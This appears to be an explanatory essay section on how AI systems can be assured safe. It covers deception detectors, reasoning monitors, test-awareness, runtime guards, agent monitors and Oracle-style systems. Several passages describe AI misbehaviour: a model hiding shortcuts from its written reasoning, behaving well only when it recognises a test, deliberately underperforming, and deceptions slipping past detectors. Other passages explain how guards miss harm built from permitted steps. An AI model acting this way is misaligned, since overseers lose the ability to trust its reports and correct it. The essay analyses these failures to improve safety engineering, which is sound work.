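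Proofs can still correct explanations that look sound. Earlier researchers had identified two components of GPT-2 that seemed to detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences and found the expected pattern in all 60 for one component and in 36 for the other. They then tried to certify that each component would keep attending to the same word after a very small change to the input. They succeeded in every case for the first component, but in only 1.7% of cases for the second.

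Finding a goal or an intention to deceive is far harder than any of this. Suppose researchers built a deception detector that catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The detector flags 99 of them, together with about 10,000 honest answers. This would be very useful to reviewers, who would have to read only about 1% of the answers. But the detector would miss one deceptive answer in 100, and a system that learned which deceptions go unnoticed could produce more of that kind. A proof would also have to rule out the deceptions the detector misses.

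### Behaviour and written reasoning as evidence

Developers can also infer a system's aims from what it does and from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This evidence is useful but not reliable enough to serve as a proof.

Training could make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Suppose developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts and, by mistake, also penalise it for mentioning them in its reasoning. The model can then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts, even if it takes just as many, so the developers may unintentionally teach it to hide them. If the share it leaves unmentioned rises from 10% to 35%, someone monitoring only the reasoning would miss more than a third of the shortcuts.

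Behaviour in tests has a similar weakness if the system can recognise a test. The evaluation group Apollo, quoted by the AI news outlet Transformer in September 2026, said that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra seemed aware of being evaluated so often that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI wrote that if the model deliberately underperformed to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it". In a later revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Its November system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported still more signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

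Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety the more often a system recognises them. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. If it recognises 90% of tests, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, so passing them all would be strong evidence that developers do not have such a system. If it recognises 99.9%, the chance is about 90%, and passing them all is almost no evidence. Developers can lower the recognition rate by making tests more realistic, but they can't easily measure it for a system that does not reveal what it has recognised.

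### A system that does what its maker intended

Khlaaf argues that even if researchers overcame all of this and proved that a system's aims exactly match its maker's intentions, they would still not have shown that it is safe. She regards "value alignment" as one kind of system requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what people want a system to do. Safety concerns the harm that a system may do to others, which can come from the intended behaviour itself as well as from a failure to achieve it. For example, a lender's system could perfectly meet a requirement to recover as much debt as the law allows, and drive families out of their homes by doing so.

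Khlaaf extends the argument to developers who specify values meant to prevent harm, because a complex system can meet the specification and still cause harm that nobody explored. She therefore wants engineers to assess the risks separately, however good the intended behaviour seems, and criticises AI developers for treating alignment as a substitute for that assessment.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument suggests the reply that an AGI will meet situations outside a risk assessment, which covers the hazards people thought of, for uses they defined. An aim may still apply in those situations. A nurse who wants patients to be well can notice a danger missing from the ward's checklist, and a system that aims to avoid hurting people would have a reason to look for new ways its actions might hurt them.

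This reply is a good reason to care about aims, but it works only for a system that tries not to harm anyone, not for one that is merely loyal to its maker, like the lender's. It also assumes that the aim generalises. During training, a system that avoids harm may behave identically to one that avoids only the harm its evaluators would notice. The two differ only when a harm is hard to see, and nobody can yet tell them apart by reading their weights.

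A system with a good aim can still make wrong predictions, just as a well-meaning nurse can give a fatal dose if the label on the bottle is wrong. Hospitals therefore check labels and doses even when they trust their nurses, and Khlaaf's assessments would serve the same purpose for any application that engineers can define.

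## Restricting what the system may do or say

Developers can leave an AI system unverified and add a guard, a separate component that allows or blocks each action while the system runs. The guard checks what the system is about to do and doesn't need to know the reasoning behind it. Developers of AI agents use this approach more than any other today, and many experts want it to improve. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better frameworks for managing agents' permissions third in importance, six places above formal verification.

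### One check, step by step

Suppose an airline's AI agent can change bookings, and the airline requires anyone who wants a change to prove who they are first. A customer asks to move to a later flight.

1. The agent proposes an action, "change the flight on this booking". It has no direct access to the booking system, so the proposal goes to the guard.
2. The guard looks up the type of action. The rule covers changes to bookings but not, for example, searches for flights.
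3. The guard checks its own record of the conversation for a successful identity check and finds none.
4. It blocks the change and sends the agent the reason.
5. The agent asks the customer for a passport number, the airline's system confirms it, and the guard records this.
6. The agent proposes the change again, and the guard permits it.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like this, although the checker was a language model. A few lines of ordinary code would be enough to enforce this rule. Engineers could prove that the agent never changes a booking before an identity check, and the proof would hold however capable the agent was and whatever its goals. They would have to make sure that every change goes through the guard and that the agent cannot alter the guard or its records. The agent could still move the customer to the wrong flight, because the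 rule only concerns identity.

### The case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards because, in their view, nobody yet understands a large trained network well enough to assure the network itself. A guard only has to check the circumstances that arise, and it can be much simpler than the system it monitors.

One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace called a geofence. A conventional navigation system supplies the aircraft's position to the guard, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. Since neither system uses AI, engineers can assure both by established methods, whatever software is flying the aircraft.

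A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to detect pedestrians to stop the car from hitting them, and that usually takes machine learning, which nobody knows how to assure. A simple emergency brake avoids this problem but covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Designers can sometimes change the task instead, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

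How much safety a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the first. Suppose an AI system proposes something unsafe once in 10,000 decisions, and a guard misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000. Together they would fail once in 100 million decisions, but only if their failures are independent. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, there is no feasible way to establish independence, because some situations are hard for both components.

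A guard that is simple enough to verify allows a better argument. Suppose that engineers are 99.9% confident that the guard has no faults at all. A failure then requires both an unsafe proposal and a faulty guard, so its probability per decision is at most

$$0.0001 \times 0.001 = 0.0000001,$$

or one in 10 million. The multiplication is easier to justify here, because the guard either had a fault or didn't before the situation arose. Even if the AI system proposed something unsafe every time, the chance that any of it ever got through would be at most 1 in 1,000. The bound applies only to the harms that the guard's rule covers.

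Bloomfield and Rushby are much less hopeful about guards for general-purpose AI. A guard given only a request to rewrite a text can't distinguish a user improving an essay in a second language from one disguising plagiarism. They conclude that general rules, such as ethical principles, cannot provide assurance for a tool with no stated use. They want developers to let whoever builds a specific application attach guards suited to it. For systems closer to AGI, they expect guards may prove inadequate and put more weight on making society resilient to failures.

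### What "guardrails" can mean

Developers often call all these protections "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a paper on the subject, cautions that this idea may be too simple and suggests using safety engineering to develop more specific ways of controlling risk. A road guardrail stands in a known place, and engineers can test it with vehicles of known weight and speed. In AI, the word can refer to measures that provide very different levels of protection, such as a fixed permission check, a second model that screens messages, or a habit trained into the model itself.

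A trained habit is the hardest kind of restriction to rely on because it depends on the model's own understanding of the situation. If the model mistakes a real patient for a character in a story, the habit will probably be based on the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal guardrails can help but say that nobody can guarantee how much. They also worry that, as models improve, developers will trust them more and remove external checks.

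Fixing each failure after it occurs may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen practically all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's.

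### How well guards work on language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. It describes runtime monitoring, or checking an agent while it works, as the most mature way to enforce a rule. But monitoring guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to predict an agent's unsafe behaviour before it happens. Wang and Wei first recorded 30 runs of each task and described each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From the recordings, they estimated how likely each combination of facts is to lead to each other combination. The monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from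 its current state, and it intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by a simulated household agent by 65.37%.

| What the monitor does | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns the agent, which then reconsiders | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The 65.37% is the drop from the first row to the second. Despite this large improvement, one run in seven was still unsafe, and the stricter monitor prevented most of the useful work. The measured improvement also doesn't prove a limit. The statistical guarantee that Wang and Wei discuss would need at least 185 recorded runs, and they used 30.

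False alarms are another drawback. In driving simulations, the same method raised none at a threshold of 30%, but flagged 75% of safe scenarios at 50% and all of them at 70%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules caught about 70% of attacks on AI agents but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, more than 99% of the rules' alarms would be false.

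The review's other prominent result, from Sah and colleagues, looks much worse for guards. A guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks with simulated customers. Each model tried every task three times under each of three arrangements, making 2,970 runs in total. In the first arrangement, the agent acted directly. The second added a planning step and a checker with general instructions, and the third also gave the checker the company's rules. The same model acted as both agent and checker.

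| Model and setting | Safe and correct, no checker | Safe and correct, checker with rules | Correct, no checker | Correct, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

In this study, the share of tasks done safely and correctly was close to zero without a checker, and with one it stayed the same or rose slightly. Dantas and colleagues list the study as evidence that enforcement reduces this share, which the figures don't support. The study does show that an agent can still be very unsafe when the blocking rate is high. The 94% is for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, where the agent completed 21.5% of the tasks with the checker in place, and nearly all of those runs still contained a violation.

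Most violations in that setting involved data that had not come from the customer or the shop's records. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to trace where data came from, because a language model is unreliable at this. They also found that agents rarely recovered after being blocked, and that planning and checking together at least doubled the text the models had to process.

Better designs can avoid some of these drawbacks. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers an agent towards a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. A guard therefore need not make an agent less useful when the rules are clear and a permitted alternative exists. However, these results measure compliance with the rules as written, and people or models can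 make mistakes when they translate a requirement into formal rules.

None of these percentages should be taken as a general estimate. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence with GRADE, a scale from medicine, and gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The claim based on Sah and colleagues' work received this rating because it rests on one study of one type of task and reports no confidence interval for the main figures. The evidence for the household monitor was also rated "Very Low". Both studies used models far weaker than today's. Current models might recover from a block more easily, but they might also complete tasks in more ways that the rules don't cover.

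### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A guard that checks one action at a time can approve every step towards a bad result. In an example from Wang and Wei, a household agent turns on the stove to boil water, then goes to the front porch to fetch a package. Both actions are allowed. The danger comes from leaving the stove on unattended, and it grows with time, so there is no single action to forbid.

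Suppose an agent controls two pumps that keep a mine dry. It may switch off either one for maintenance, but the mine floods if both are off. A guard that checks each command separately permits "switch off pump A" and later "switch off pump B". To prevent the flood, the guard has to track which pumps are running and permit a command only if at least one will still be on afterwards. The three states with at least one pump on then form a safe set that the agent can never leave.

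The solution works because somebody knew that the two pumps depend on each other. An agent with 1,000 different commands has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but engineers need a model of the world to identify the harmful ones. The guard also needs all the relevant information. If a second agent controls pump B and has its own guard, each guard may act as if the other pump is running.

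When an action consists of sending a message, much of its effect depends on the reader. Suppose the agent can't control the pumps and may only send reports to the mine's engineer. It reports by mistake that pump B is overheating, and the engineer switches that pump off while pump A is under repair, which floods the mine. The guard followed its rule, because the rule allows reports. Human readers can also provide protection, since the engineer might have checked first or a second person might have noticed the error, but a proof can't rely on this.

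### Systems that only answer questions

If actions are hard to check, developers could limit the system to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, call such a system an Oracle AI. They conclude that it might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but could still be dangerous.

An Oracle AI can't move money or start a machine directly, so people have time to think before they act on an answer. They can also ask for a second opinion or ignore it. However, people build such a system to use its answers, and the more they trust it, the less they will check them. If a company automatically carries out whatever the system recommends, the system is in effect an agent.

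Requiring a system's answers to be accurate doesn't make them harmless, because some predictions affect what they predict. Suppose a newspaper asks whether a certain bank will fail this month and promises to publish the answer. If the answer is yes, customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the bank will have a 98% chance of failing. If the answer is no, the chance is only 5%. "Yes" would therefore have a 98% chance of being correct, and "no" a 95% chance. A system built only to give the answer most likely to be correct would say yes and probably ruin the bank, even though that was not its goal. A safeguard that checked only for accuracy would allow the answer.

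Limiting the answer's length doesn't help here, since a single word is enough. The newspaper could keep the answer private, but that restricts the reader, not the system.

### A system that outputs only mathematics

The narrowest useful system might be one that outputs only mathematical theorems with machine-checked proofs. A small proof checker would check its output, and mathematics seems far removed from anything that could hurt people.

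On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, along with machine-checked proofs. An internal Claude model had found the results. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in such a grid is very hard, and cryptographers use this difficulty to protect data against future quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time.

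Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size $n = 1{,}024$, an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps needs $2^{1024}$ steps, while one that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps needs $2^{100}$. The second number is vastly smaller but still far more steps than any computer could carry out. These formulas illustrate the difference and are not the running times of the actual attacks.

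The practical effect therefore depended on details that experts had to work out. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM, used to exchange secret keys, and ML-DSA, used for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards.

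These papers did not make anyone's data readable, but the proof checker was not the reason. It checks whether a statement is true, not what people can do with it, so it would have accepted a theorem that broke both standards just as readily. An earlier attack, described in July in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), did more damage to its target. It significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers, but it did not affect any system in use.

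Other discoveries do concern systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Within months, mathematical findings had led the US government to call for a faster move to the new standards and both companies to speed up their own. The government made its call before the announcement, and the companies now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

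That effect may well be beneficial, since Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They reported the weaknesses to the government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. This human review, rather than the narrowness of the subject, limited the risk. Banning cryptography as a topic would not automatically provide the same protection, because a theorem about points in a grid need not mention encryption.

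### What a restriction can guarantee

A guard can guarantee a limit on the actions it controls. Suppose an office assistant can spend money only through a payment system that allows £100 per order and £2,000 per month. If a fault makes the assistant repeat a £100 order every minute, the monthly limit stops it after 20 orders. The company can't lose more than £2,000 a month in this way, however clever or badly designed the assistant is. The limits don't control what the assistant buys with that money. The spending guarantee depends on the payment system being correct, on the assistant having no other way to pay, and on people keeping the limit in place. Engineers can investigate all three conditions without understanding the assistant.

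If a computer has no connection to a hospital's network, software running on it can't delete the hospital's records directly. Engineers can check this isolation by inspecting the cables and wireless equipment, which is much easier than inspecting the software's aims. No checker can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one, so a checker that never approves an unsafe program will also reject some safe ones. People have to accept those rejections to get the guarantee.

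For answers, a guarantee is possible when people decide beforehand what they will do in response to each one. Let $Y$ be the set of answers the system may give, and let $f(y)$ be what people will do if the answer is $y$. They need to establish that

$$f(y) \text{ is acceptable for every } y \in Y.$$

Suppose the system may only name one of three treatments that a doctor has approved for a patient. The doctor has to judge only three cases, and even a malicious system can do no worse than choose the least effective of them. If the system makes ten such choices in a row, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and some of the treatments may be dangerous in combination. A guard can still check for known drug interactions. But if the system may write its own treatment plan, the doctor can't approve every possible answer in advance and has to judge the plan after reading it.
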